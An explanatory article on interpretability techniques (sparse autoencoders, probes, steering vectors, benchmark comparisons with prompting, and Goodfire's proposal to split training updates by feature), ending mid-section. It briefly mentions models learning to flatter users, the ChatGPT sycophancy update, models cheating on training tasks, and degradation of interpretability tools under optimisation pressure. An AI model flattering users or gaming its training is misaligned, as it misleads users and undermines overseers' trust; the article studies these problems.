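# Using interpretability to adjust language models from written feedback and to reduce hallucinations

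## Features, probes and preference training: the background

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a neural network turns input into output, by examining the numbers the network computes along the way. Researchers first used it to explain models. Some now use it to change a chatbot's behavior in response to a complaint written in ordinary words, to control what the chatbot learns from human ratings, and to reduce its false statements. Much of the published work on these uses comes from Goodfire, a San Francisco company that sells interpretability tools and so has a stake in how well they perform.

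### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for the token, called its activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes something from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds the result back to it. The vector after layer 19 is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that layers 1 to 19 have added. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token.

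A network usually represents a concept with a combination of neurons rather than a single one. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Combinations like these let a network with tens of thousands of neurons represent millions of concepts. Geometrically, each combination is a direction in the space of activations, and a feature is a direction that corresponds to a concept a person can name, such as "playful tone" or "this claim is doubtful". The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

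Researchers disagree about whether such directions are a network's natural units. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, claimed that single neurons are far easier to interpret than the field had concluded. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. With modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work solid but partly overstated, and rejects the before-and-after comparison as not like for like. The disagreement matters less for changing behaviour, because a direction can be useful without being fundamental, as long as it tracks the concept and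 adjusting it shifts the output.

### Three tools for reading and changing activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features that nobody specified in advance. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath (2024), in *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, describes one that the company trained on the residual stream of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at layer 19, using a million chat conversations. From an activation x, the SAE computes

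h = ReLU(Ex + b)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and h has many more entries than x, one for each feature. It then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dh + c. Each column of the matrix D is a feature's direction, and each entry of h measures how strongly that feature is present. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The left-hand term penalises a poor copy, and the right-hand term penalises the total size of the entries in h. The second penalty drives most entries to zero, so each token has only a few active features.

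The features in the dictionary start without labels. To label each one, McGrath's team collected passages that activated it, weakly as well as strongly, and asked Claude, Anthropic's model, what the passages had in common. To check a label, they had a language model use it to tell a passage that activated the feature from one that did not, then repeated the test with features whose labels were close in meaning. The method worked poorly for many of the most influential features. These often occur on punctuation and special marker tokens, and Claude tended to describe the token instead of the information that the model under study had stored there. Anyone who selects features by their labels will be affected by these errors.

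To edit a feature, McGrath changes its entry in h, decodes the new list, and adds back the error x − x̂ to preserve whatever the SAE failed to capture. The model then runs its remaining layers on the edited activation. Strengthening a behaviour usually required editing only one feature, while suppressing a behaviour often required editing several. Some features that looked just as promising had little or no effect.

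A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations to predict a label chosen in advance, such as "this claim is false". The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, which measures how far the activation lies along a direction. To steer a model, a researcher instead adds a direction, called a steering vector, to the activation at a chosen strength to make a behaviour more or less likely.

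One way to get a direction for either purpose is to subtract one average activation from another. Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and someone recorded the activations for three playful answers and three plain ones.

| Answer | Activation | Score along (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Playful | (4, 3) | 11 |
| Playful | (2, 4) | 8 |
| Playful | (3, 2) | 8 |
| Plain | (0, 2) | 2 |
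| Plain | (3, 3) | 9 |
| Plain | (0, 1) | 1 |

The playful answers average (3, 3) and the plain ones average (1, 2). Subtracting the second from the first gives the difference-in-means vector, (2, 1). Used as a probe, this vector gives the activation (4, 3) a score of 2×4 + 1×3 = 11. The two averages score 9 and 4, so a natural cut-off is 6.5, halfway between them. That cut-off sorts five of the six answers correctly but labels the plain answer at (3, 3) as playful.

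The same vector can also be used to steer. A token at (1, 1) has a score of 3. Adding half the vector moves it to (2, 1.5), with a score of 5.5. Adding twice the vector moves it to (5, 3), with a score of 13, which is higher than that of any real example. Later layers then receive an input unlike those in training, which is a likely reason why heavy steering tends to spoil a model's text.

In the Persuasion interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the Northeastern University computer scientist distinguishes the information a network's representation contains from what the network uses it for. Reading the representation with an accurate probe shows that the information is there, but it may not affect the model's choice of words. Steering tests whether it does, by changing the direction the probe reads and observing the output.

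One measure of how good a probe is is AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the table, a playful answer can be paired with a plain one in nine ways, and the playful answer scores higher in seven of them, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

Calibration depends on the size of a probe's scores, while AUC depends only on their order. If a calibrated probe gives each of a hundred claims an 80% chance of being false, about eighty of them are false. A probe that gives 0.97 to every false claim and 0.93 to every true one has a perfect AUC, but its scores are useless as probabilities. The order is enough for someone who reviews the most suspicious claims by hand, but a model that withdrew every claim scoring above 0.5 would withdraw all the true ones too.

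### How training compresses what people want

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, by learning to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then shape its behaviour in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they supply example answers, and the model learns to imitate them token by token. This training does not distinguish the parts of an example that the developer cared about from the incidental parts.

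Preference training works from comparisons instead. A preference pair is one prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected by a person or by another model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate model to score the answers. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training, called the policy, gives to answer y, and π₀(y) for the probability under a frozen copy from before training. For each pair, DPO minimises

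−log σ( β [ log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how tightly the loss ties the policy to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the policy comes to favour the chosen answer by a wider margin than the frozen copy did.

That formula doesn't include the reason for the choice. Suppose the chosen answer is correct, short and opens with a compliment, while the rejected one is wrong, long and blunt. The person who compared them may have cared only about correctness, but DPO pushes the policy towards the whole chosen answer, including the compliment. If compliments are common enough in chosen answers, the model can learn to flatter even though nobody intended it.

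In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes the higher-rewarded answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward commonly comes from a model fitted to people's comparisons of answers, and a single number again stands for everything they liked and disliked. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* that it is unclear whether models trained this way accurately learn the preferences behind the feedback.

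Developers can miss what such training has changed. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by Goodfire's chief executive Eric Ho, gives the example of an April 2025 update that left ChatGPT flattering its users extravagantly and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was off before release, but the problem became clear only when users reported it.

### Hallucination as a countable error

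In the sense useful for measurement, a hallucination is a specific, checkable claim that a model states as fact and that is false or unsupported. People also use the word more loosely, for almost any chatbot mistake. "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1931" is a hallucination because the bridge opened in 1937. The hedged claim "the bridge may date from the 1930s" and the opinion "the bridge is ugly" are not hallucinations. A claim is unsupported if a checker finds no backing for it in the available evidence, such as search results or a document the user supplied, even if nobody can show that it is false.

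This definition makes hallucinations countable, though the count depends on who picks out the claims and who checks them. A model can also lower its count just by saying less, and can bring it to zero by refusing every question.

### Goodfire and the three promises

McGrath listed the three uses together in early 2026, in a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A critic had asked why Goodfire would not promise to turn away the companies that build the most capable models. McGrath thought it highly unlikely, for commercial reasons, that these companies would become customers, but he wanted to keep some options open. He wrote that there might be intermediate techniques that are good for alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend) and that raise its capabilities by a small, bounded amount. His examples were efficiently adjusting behaviour in response to natural-language feedback,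 controlling what a model learns from preferences, and reducing hallucinations. He suggested, with caveats, that these could make sense to sell, but he gave no results for them in that remark.

The examples belong to a larger Goodfire programme called intentional design, which McGrath set out in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* in February 2026. He objects that ordinary training discards most of the information in an expert's written comments, which carry far more than a reward or a binary label. A model that trains on arithmetic worked out in pirate-speak gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. McGrath wants to split each training update into named features, so that a person, or a language model with a written set of principles, can keep the arithmetic and drop the pirate-speak. He calls this a long-term goal and says that Goodfire's current techniques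 can shape relatively simple behaviours. Critics doubt that the approach is safe at all because, as *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* argues, optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it.

The programme's first concrete demonstration was reducing hallucinations. Goodfire's funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, puts the reduction at half, while its research announcement puts it at 58% in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, "when run with our probing harness". The 58% figure therefore describes the trained model together with extra machinery running alongside it. In November 2026 Goodfire followed with a method for discouraging models from cheating on their training tasks. Booth (2026), in *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior*, reported for TIME that the company had tried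 the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest systems.

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It raised $50 million in 2025 from investors including Anthropic (Verdict, *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research*), and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire advertises its product Silico as "the first platform for intentional model design". Silico costs enterprise customers $1,000 per seat per month. Research engagements with Goodfire's engineers can reach seven figures, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

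Goodfire has also moved closer to the leading developers since McGrath's remark. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes repeated talks between OpenAI and Goodfire in the summer of 2026. In November OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs, for debugging and alignment.

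### Four questions for any result

A lower probe score is weak evidence that the model's behaviour has changed, because the probe only estimates that behaviour. For hallucinations, someone has to check whether the model's claims are true.

A model can make fewer false claims by saying less, so a drop in hallucinations means little without a measure of how much information the model still gives users. Steering and retraining can also damage unrelated skills, so a careful experiment tests those too.

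Interpretability methods should be compared with simpler ones, such as asking for a playful tone in the prompt or fine-tuning on a set of playful answers. McGrath concedes that ordinary DPO on paired answers with and without the accent would work for his pirate example. The comparison also matters because SAEs, which map a model's features, generally failed to outperform simpler methods when researchers used them for practical tasks such as lie detection, according to Astral Codex Ten.

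Has anyone outside the team that built the method reproduced the result? Even a careful evaluation is not independent when the same company designs the technique, chooses the test and sells the product. Goodfire does publish its research freely, as Booth notes, which at least gives outsiders something to check.

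## Steering a running model from a description in words

A person who wants a more playful chatbot normally types the request into the prompt. Steering instead turns the request into a change to the model's activations as it generates text, without changing its weights. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to find the direction in activation space that matches the request. Researchers have tried looking up a feature whose label fits the description, building a vector from answers that do and don't fit it, and training a second network to translate text into vectors.

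### What adding a vector does

If x is a token's activation at some layer and v is the steering vector, the later layers receive

x′ = x + αv

where α is the strength. (Many papers write h for the activation, so the formula often appears as h′ = h + αv.) A negative α pushes the model away from the concept. The software usually makes the addition at one layer and for every token.

Suppose a model is about to complete "The capital of France is", and its activation has just two numbers, (0, 1). The rest of the network only scores three words, each with its own direction. The directions are (0, 5) for "Paris", (1, 3) for the jokey "Paree" and (2, −2) for "Whee". To score a word, the network multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the word's direction and adds the results, so "Paris" scores 0×0 + 1×5 = 5, "Paree" scores 3 and "Whee" scores −2. To get probabilities, the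 model raises e to each score and divides each result by their total. The vector for playfulness is v = (1, 0).

| Strength α | Activation | "Paris" | "Paree" | "Whee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 88% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 3 | (3, 1) | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| 6 | (6, 1) | 0.5% | 27% | 73% |

At strength 3 the most likely answer is playful and still correct, but at strength 6 it is nonsense. Adding αv raises each word's score by α times the overlap between v and that word's direction. "Whee" has the largest overlap, so any α that raises the playful answer's score also raises the score of "Whee".

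Real networks show a similar pattern, even though they have many layers between the edit and the output. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of several steering methods and found that stronger steering always made answers less relevant to the user's request. As they increased the strength, the concept generally became more prominent when they steered at a later layer, but at earlier layers it became more prominent and then faded.

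### Looking up a labelled feature

Goodfire's 2024 preview let users talk to Llama-3-8B in an ordinary chat window, turn labelled SAE features up or down, and see how the answers changed.

Editing a feature uses the same formula. Suppose a user moves feature j from its current value h_j to a new value. The SAE's error and the other features stay the same, so the activation changes by (new value − h_j) × d_j, where d_j is the feature's column in the decoder matrix D. This column corresponds to v in the formula, and the change in value corresponds to α. Moving a feature from 0.5 to 4, for example, adds 3.5 × d_j. If the software pins the feature to a fixed value, the push varies from token to token, and a token on which the feature is already strong gets only a small push.

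Labels describe when features are active, so searching them for "playful" could find features that are active on jokes but don't cause them. McGrath and colleagues therefore also ranked features by their estimated effect on the answer. For a given output token, they took its raw score minus the average score of all possible tokens. They then calculated how much a small increase in each feature would raise this difference, and summed the results over every position in the conversation. The interface displayed the top features, and users could set each one anywhere between plus and minus its highest value in the labelling data. An SAE never produces negative values by itself, but the team allowed them as a way to block a feature.

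McGrath's team guessed that some promising features had no effect because several layers each write part of the same concept. An SAE at layer 19 would capture only what the model had written by then, so edits there would miss what later layers add. The team also found "echo" features, near-duplicates that respond to similar text. The SAE's training penalty does not discourage these duplicates, since two features at strength ½ incur the same penalty as one at strength 1. Blocking one can leave the other active, which may be why suppressing a behaviour often took several edits. The team did not test either explanation in the preview.

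Goodfire no longer offers this tool. The company has deprecated both the SAE demo and its programming interface, according to a February 2026 note on *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, its November 2024 post promoting feature steering to developers.

### Building a vector from contrasting answers

A dictionary of features may have no good entry for the trait someone wants. The alternative is to manufacture examples of the trait and subtract, as in the difference-in-means vector described earlier. Chen and colleagues automated this in 2025 under the name persona vectors, and demonstrated it on traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Their pipeline starts from a trait's name and a short description:

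1. A language model reads the description and writes pairs of opposing system prompts, one telling the model to show the trait and the other telling it to avoid it. It also writes questions likely to bring the trait out.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Another model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, and the pipeline drops answers that did not follow their prompt.
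4. The pipeline averages the activations over the remaining answers of each kind. The average with the trait minus the average without it is the persona vector.

The scoring step matters because models don't always follow instructions. Without it, a model's refusals to play an evil character would count as examples of evil, and the vector would point partly towards refusing. Once extracted, a persona vector works without the prompts that produced it. It can be used to steer the running model or, separately, during fine-tuning.

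Wu and colleagues used a similar method to turn descriptions into vectors, but the answers they compared were less closely matched. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 72 answers that included the concept. The model they planned to steer wrote the 72 answers without it, in response to different instructions. The difference between the averages may therefore include GPT-4o-mini's writing style and the change of subject, as well as the concept. Pairing answers to the same question, as Chen and colleagues did, removes much of that noise.

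### Training a translator from text to vectors

Both of those routes need fresh work for every new description. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) did this work once, by training a hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as part of another network. The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the model it will steer, with some of the later layers removed. It reads a description such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and each of its layers also takes as input the main model's activations on the user's request. It computes a vector from the final token of the description, and the software adds this vector to the main model's residual stream.

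Sun's team trained HyperSteer on about 16,000 descriptions, each paired with 72 requests. For each request, GPT-4o-mini had written an answer that fit both the request and the description. The team kept the main model frozen and adjusted HyperSteer until its vectors made the main model likely to give those answers.

The translator can then steer from descriptions that were not in its training set. On a scale from 0 to 2, explained below, HyperSteer scored 0.934 on 500 unseen descriptions with Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, while putting the request in the prompt scored 1.091. On descriptions from its training set, HyperSteer scored 1.091 and prompting 1.075. The paper's abstract describes HyperSteer as on par with prompting, which is true only for the training descriptions. A version given only the description, without the user's request, scored much lower on the unseen set, at 0.633.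 The best vector for a description such as "use legal language" apparently depends on what the user wants written, such as a recipe or a contract.

LatentQA (2024) trains one model, the decoder, to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations, such as what tone its next reply will have. To steer the other model, a researcher writes the answer they want the decoder to give, then works backwards to find a change in that model that makes this answer more likely. The benchmark comparisons below don't include LatentQA, so it is hard to say how well it would work compared with prompting.

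### AxBench: steering against prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench provides a common scale for comparing these methods. Wu and colleagues steered the two-billion-parameter and nine-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 at two layers each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features with automatic labels. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the team placed it before the user's request.

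For each concept, the models answered ten everyday requests in up to 128 tokens. The team tried 14 steering strengths, used half the requests to choose the best one and scored the method on the other half. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

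An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. Any zero makes the whole score zero, so a method can't score well by inserting the concept into gibberish. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is only moderately reliable. When five people rated a sample of the answers, their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.58 with the judge's.

The table gives averages over both models and both layers. The last column shows results from a separate test of how well each method distinguished text containing the concept from text without it.

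| Method | How it works | Steering score (0–2) | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts an instruction before the request | 0.894 | – |
| LoReFT | Trains small edits to activations at several layers | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and to steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts one average activation from another | 0.239 | 0.942 |
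| SAE feature | Uses the feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | Uses the weights of a trained classifier | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored highest on both models, with about 1.07 on the larger and roughly 0.7 on the smaller, and its lead was wider on the larger one. LoReFT and LoRA, which Wu's team classed as fine-tuning, came next. Of the methods that add a single direction, only ReFT-r1, which the team invented, came close to them.

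A direction can detect a concept very well and still be nearly useless for steering a model to produce it, so detection accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a steering direction. The linear probe had an AUC of 0.940 but the worst steering score in the table. The team also tried choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept in labelled examples, instead of by the features' own labels. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

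I would not read the ranking as a verdict on tone or manner, however, since the benchmark mostly tests something else.

Many of its concepts are topics, such as references to Java interfaces or legal terminology, and the model was prompted to mention the topic even where it made no sense. The methods could rank differently on a test of instructions like "be warmer" or "be more concise".

### Bad labels

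The SAE's poor score depends partly on Neuronpedia's labels. Like Goodfire's, these labels tend to focus on individual words, as Wu and colleagues acknowledged, so a feature may fail because it never represented the concept on its label. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this in *Steering LLMs?* by discarding the automatic labels.

They replaced them with the tags that users put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each feature, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it was active and looked for the tag whose posts it picked out best. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features with little apparent influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

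With labels from several of the forums, SAE features in Gemma-2-9B scored about as well on AxBench as LoRA had. The new labels were simpler, and prompting also improved with them, staying ahead of the SAE features. The gap between prompting and SAE features mostly closed when only the presence of the concept was rated.

Some of the gain came from picking features that steer well, not just from better labels. The features that Jørgensen and Hansen selected beat randomly chosen ones even when both groups kept their old Neuronpedia labels. Because they kept only the 50 best matches, their result shows that a well-chosen feature can steer the model towards a topic such as baseball, but the dictionary may have no suitable feature for a user's request. Jørgensen and Hansen are unenthusiastic about practical use, and describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

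### Side effects and unreliable vectors

AxBench measures damage only in the steered answers, so a model could score well while getting worse at arithmetic or easier to talk into harmful replies. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on the same two sizes of Gemma 2 and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. They averaged the losses on eleven measures, each expressed as a share of that measure's possible range.

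A newer method called A-PSR now beats prompting, the previous leader, on AxBench's own score. A-PSR learns its directions from the same written instructions that the prompting baseline uses, and adjusts the strength for each token. On Gemma-2-9B it raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, but the eleven other measures fell by an average of 12% of their range. When Yang's team counted such losses, no activation method at any strength had both a stronger effect and less damage than prompting.

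That result could depend on giving all eleven measures equal weight, so the team redrew the weights at random a million times. Prompting remained unbeaten in this sense in more than 99.8% of draws for both models. When they drew weights concentrated on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. A developer who cares only about, say, mathematics might therefore do better with an activation method.

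Another experiment on Gemma-2-2B tested whether steering learned in English carries over to requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The middle columns below show the changes in score for English requests, in points out of 2. The last column shows the share of the overall improvement that carried over to the other languages.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept |
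|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 57% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

HyperSteer did worse here than in its creators' tests, though Yang's team used a version with only four layers. Its vectors inserted the concept just as strongly in the other languages, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.34 to 0.72. A developer who checks only whether a vector has its intended effect would miss this kind of decline in the rest of the answer.

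The difference-in-means vector stayed weak even though Yang and colleagues built it from pairs of answers to the same instruction, so AxBench's mismatched examples are unlikely to be the main reason the method scored low there. Yang and colleagues also cite Tan and colleagues, who found that a steering vector's effect varies with the input and the conditions of the prompt, so a vector can improve the average result while doing little on some inputs.

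Steering can also affect abilities it wasn't meant to change. At low strengths, some vectors slightly improved Gemma-2-2B's score on a test of general knowledge. Reversing those vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Yang's team concluded that some concepts are entangled with the model's other abilities, because the direction wouldn't have mattered if any small disturbance could produce the gain.

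A smaller study on a different family of models reached a similar conclusion. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested a feature-steering tool called Auto Steer on Llama models. On the eight-billion-parameter version, Auto Steer changed behaviour more than simple prompting did (scoring 3.33 against 2.98) but reduced task performance. Prompting kept performance level with the unsteered model, and the team judged it the better overall choice. They tested only one steering method on one benchmark.

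Several teams with no product to sell have thus found prompting hard to beat. Their models were small, and Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so their results don't show how steering would perform on the largest current systems. But prompting's better score on the larger Gemma gives no reason to expect the gap to close by itself.

### What a vector offers that a prompt does not

The best argument for steering is that its strength, α, can be adjusted by degrees. Goodfire argues that a prompt tends to force a yes-or-no choice, whereas a feature for conciseness can be set to any strength, and supports this with a chart of average answer length at different settings. The post doesn't report whether the shorter answers were still correct, or compare the feature with a prompt that asks for a particular length. Yang and colleagues agree that adjustable strength is useful, mainly because it allows stronger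 effects than their prompt achieved. But they tested only one wording of each prompt, and didn't try varying the strength with words like "slightly" or "very".

Another attraction of steering is that it persists. The software adds the vector at every token, so it stays in place throughout a long conversation, and a user can't argue it away. Sun and colleagues list forgotten instructions and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's rules) among the weaknesses of prompting. The benchmarks here don't measure this advantage because they score short answers to single requests. The drawback is that a fixed vector pushes equally hard in every situation, whereas a prompt can include a condition, such as "be playful unless the user is upset". Goodfire addressed this by letting developers switch a feature on only when the model detected a particular situation, such as an angry customer.

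Steering methods differ in how much computation they need. Adding a vector to Llama-3-8B takes 4,096 additions per token, which is negligible, while a steering prompt makes every request longer. Wu's team paid less than $0.00006 for each example used to make a new vector, so a set of 144 costs under a cent. HyperSteer needs more computation to run because its largest version, which has almost as many parameters as the two-billion-parameter model it steers, has to run as well. However, its training computation is spread over many descriptions. It fell towards 88 trillion arithmetic operations per description as the training set grew, compared with about 666 trillion for training one ReFT-r1 vector.

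All of these methods also need access to the model's activations. Someone who uses a closed model through a company's website can prompt it, but can steer it only if the company provides the controls.

### Instructions and feedback on an answer

An instruction such as "Be more concise" names a property and makes sense without a particular answer in view, whereas feedback such as "You spent two paragraphs on the history and never told me which form to fill in" responds to a specific answer. To act on the feedback, a system has to find the part of the answer at fault, work out what should have been there instead, and decide which future answers the complaint applies to, since less history is right for a question about forms but wrong for one about the Romans.

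AxBench, HyperSteer and Yang's comparison all tested standing instructions. Each starts from a description of a concept and checks whether the concept appears in answers to new requests. HyperSteer also takes the user's current request as input, but not an earlier answer and a complaint about it. A developer could ask a language model to summarize the complaint as "give less background" and steer with that, but the steering would apply to every later answer, including answers to requests for background.

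Goodfire's preview came closest to working from a particular answer, because it ranked the features that had contributed to a token the model had written. A person still had to read the list, decide which feature was responsible and choose how far to turn it down. McGrath and colleagues did not measure how often this fixed what the person disliked, or whether the fix still worked on the next question.

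## Turning written feedback into changes to the weights

A steering vector works only while the software keeps adding it. To make a correction permanent, a developer has to change the model's weights, which usually means collecting new examples and training on them. Goodfire's February 2026 essay on intentional design proposes a shorter method, in which a comment such as "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate" would determine which parts of a training update take effect.

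### Splitting an update into named parts

The essay's example is a model trained on maths worked out in pirate-speak. Each training step computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the text. Gradient descent then finds the gradient, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. The gradient for the weights is a list of billions of unlabelled numbers, so McGrath looks instead at the gradient for the activations in the residual stream, where an SAE supplies named features.

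He gives each feature f a score, called its attribution:

A(f) = (1/T) Σₜ hₜ(f) × (d(f) · gₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens, hₜ(f) is how strongly the feature is active on token t, d(f) is the feature's direction, and gₜ is the gradient at that token. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.

The essay does not specify a sign convention. Here, g is the gradient of the loss, so a negative attribution means that strengthening the feature would lower the loss. Training therefore tends to strengthen it.

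Suppose an answer has three tokens, the maths direction is (1, 0) and the pirate direction is (0, 1).

| Token | Maths activation | Pirate activation | Gradient | Maths product | Pirate product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Arrr" | 0 | 3 | (0, −2) | 0 | −6 |
| "be" | 1 | 2 | (−2, −2) | −2 | −4 |
| "four" | 2 | 1 | (−2, 1) | −4 | 1 |

The averages are −2 for maths and −3 for pirate speech, so training on this answer would strengthen both. The pirate product is positive on "four" because a stronger pirate feature would make that ordinary word less likely. We can also use the products to estimate how much the loss would change. Making the pirate feature 1% stronger on all three tokens would change it by about 0.01 × (−6 − 4 + 1) = −0.09.

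In Goodfire's real example, the same text also strengthened features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So". Nobody had set out to teach either. Once the update is in this form, the proposal continues as follows:

1. A language model compares the written complaint with the feature labels and marks the ones about pirate speech.
2. A selection algorithm keeps the maths part of the update and discards the pirate part. It could also reverse the pirate part, so that pirate text teaches the model to avoid the accent.
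3. The software changes the weights and moves on to the next example.

This approach is appealing because the developer needs no extra data and can make a different choice for every example. McGrath expects most of the early benefit to come in post-training, when the model has already formed most of its concepts and the SAE can label them.

Several things could go wrong before the selection step. Goodfire's own labelling work showed that automatic labels are often poor for influential features. The formula also gives an inactive feature a score of zero, however strongly the gradient points along it, so it can't reveal a concept that training is about to introduce. And the scores describe activations, while the update changes weights that many features share.

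McGrath acknowledges related problems. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he says that if an example involves days of the week, adjusting Monday and then waiting for Tuesday to appear in the data does little good. In his essay, he calls the decomposition "somewhat hacky" and warns that the meaning of a model's components can change during training, which would leave the labels out of date.

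### Why deleting the pirate direction fails

The obvious way to discard the pirate part is to subtract it from the gradient. For a direction d of length 1, the edited gradient is

g′ = g − (g · d)d

On the token "be", this turns (−2, −2) into (−2, 0). The layers before the edit then receive no signal to move the activation in the pirate direction.

The training text still contains pirate words, so predicting them still lowers the loss. McGrath says in the interview that this kind of projection works "very poorly", because components that support pirate speech are spread throughout the model. Backpropagation computes gradients from the output backwards, so editing the gradient at layer 19 doesn't change the gradients for later layers, which can still learn the accent. Earlier layers can learn it too, by using another direction that later layers come to associate with pirate speech.

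McGrath calls this fighting gradient descent. The alternative is to change the training conditions so that learning the unwanted behaviour no longer lowers the loss much. His favourite example is inoculation prompting, in which the developer asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and drops the request afterwards.

Suppose the model gives "Arrr" a probability of 1%, and the instruction "Talk like a pirate" raises it to 90%. The loss on a token is −log p, so it falls from 4.6 to 0.1. Training pushes up the word's score in proportion to 1 − p, which falls from 0.99 to 0.10. With the instruction in place, the model therefore learns little about pirate speech from the text, but it can still learn the maths.

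Inoculation prompting applies the same instruction to every example, which McGrath sees as its weakness. Splitting the gradient into features would show which examples need the instruction.

### The unpublished selection algorithm

Goodfire's essay claims that algorithms exist for selecting parts of an update without training circumventing the selection, but it doesn't publish any. It demonstrates only the decomposition and reports no model that learned the maths without also learning the accent.

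In the interview, McGrath gave two reasons for holding techniques back. One was commercial, and the other was that a company exploring a potentially dangerous method should be able to retreat, which is difficult if it has already published everything except the last step. The algorithm isn't announced in any of the titles on Goodfire's research page up to 11 June 2026 either. The company's published work on hallucinations uses a different mechanism, in which a probe's scores are used as rewards.

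Outside readers therefore can't test the step the proposal depends on. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* accepts that choosing parts of a gradient is structurally different from punishing a model whenever a detector finds bad thoughts, but leaves open whether that difference is enough to keep the interpretability tool reliable.

The essay does name four methods as inspiration: preventative steering, concept ablation fine-tuning, gradient routing and patterning. All four are public.

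### Supplying or removing a trait during training

Preventative steering, the other use of Chen and colleagues' persona vectors, works like inoculation prompting but uses a vector in place of the prompt. It adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the residual stream during fine-tuning and stops when training ends.

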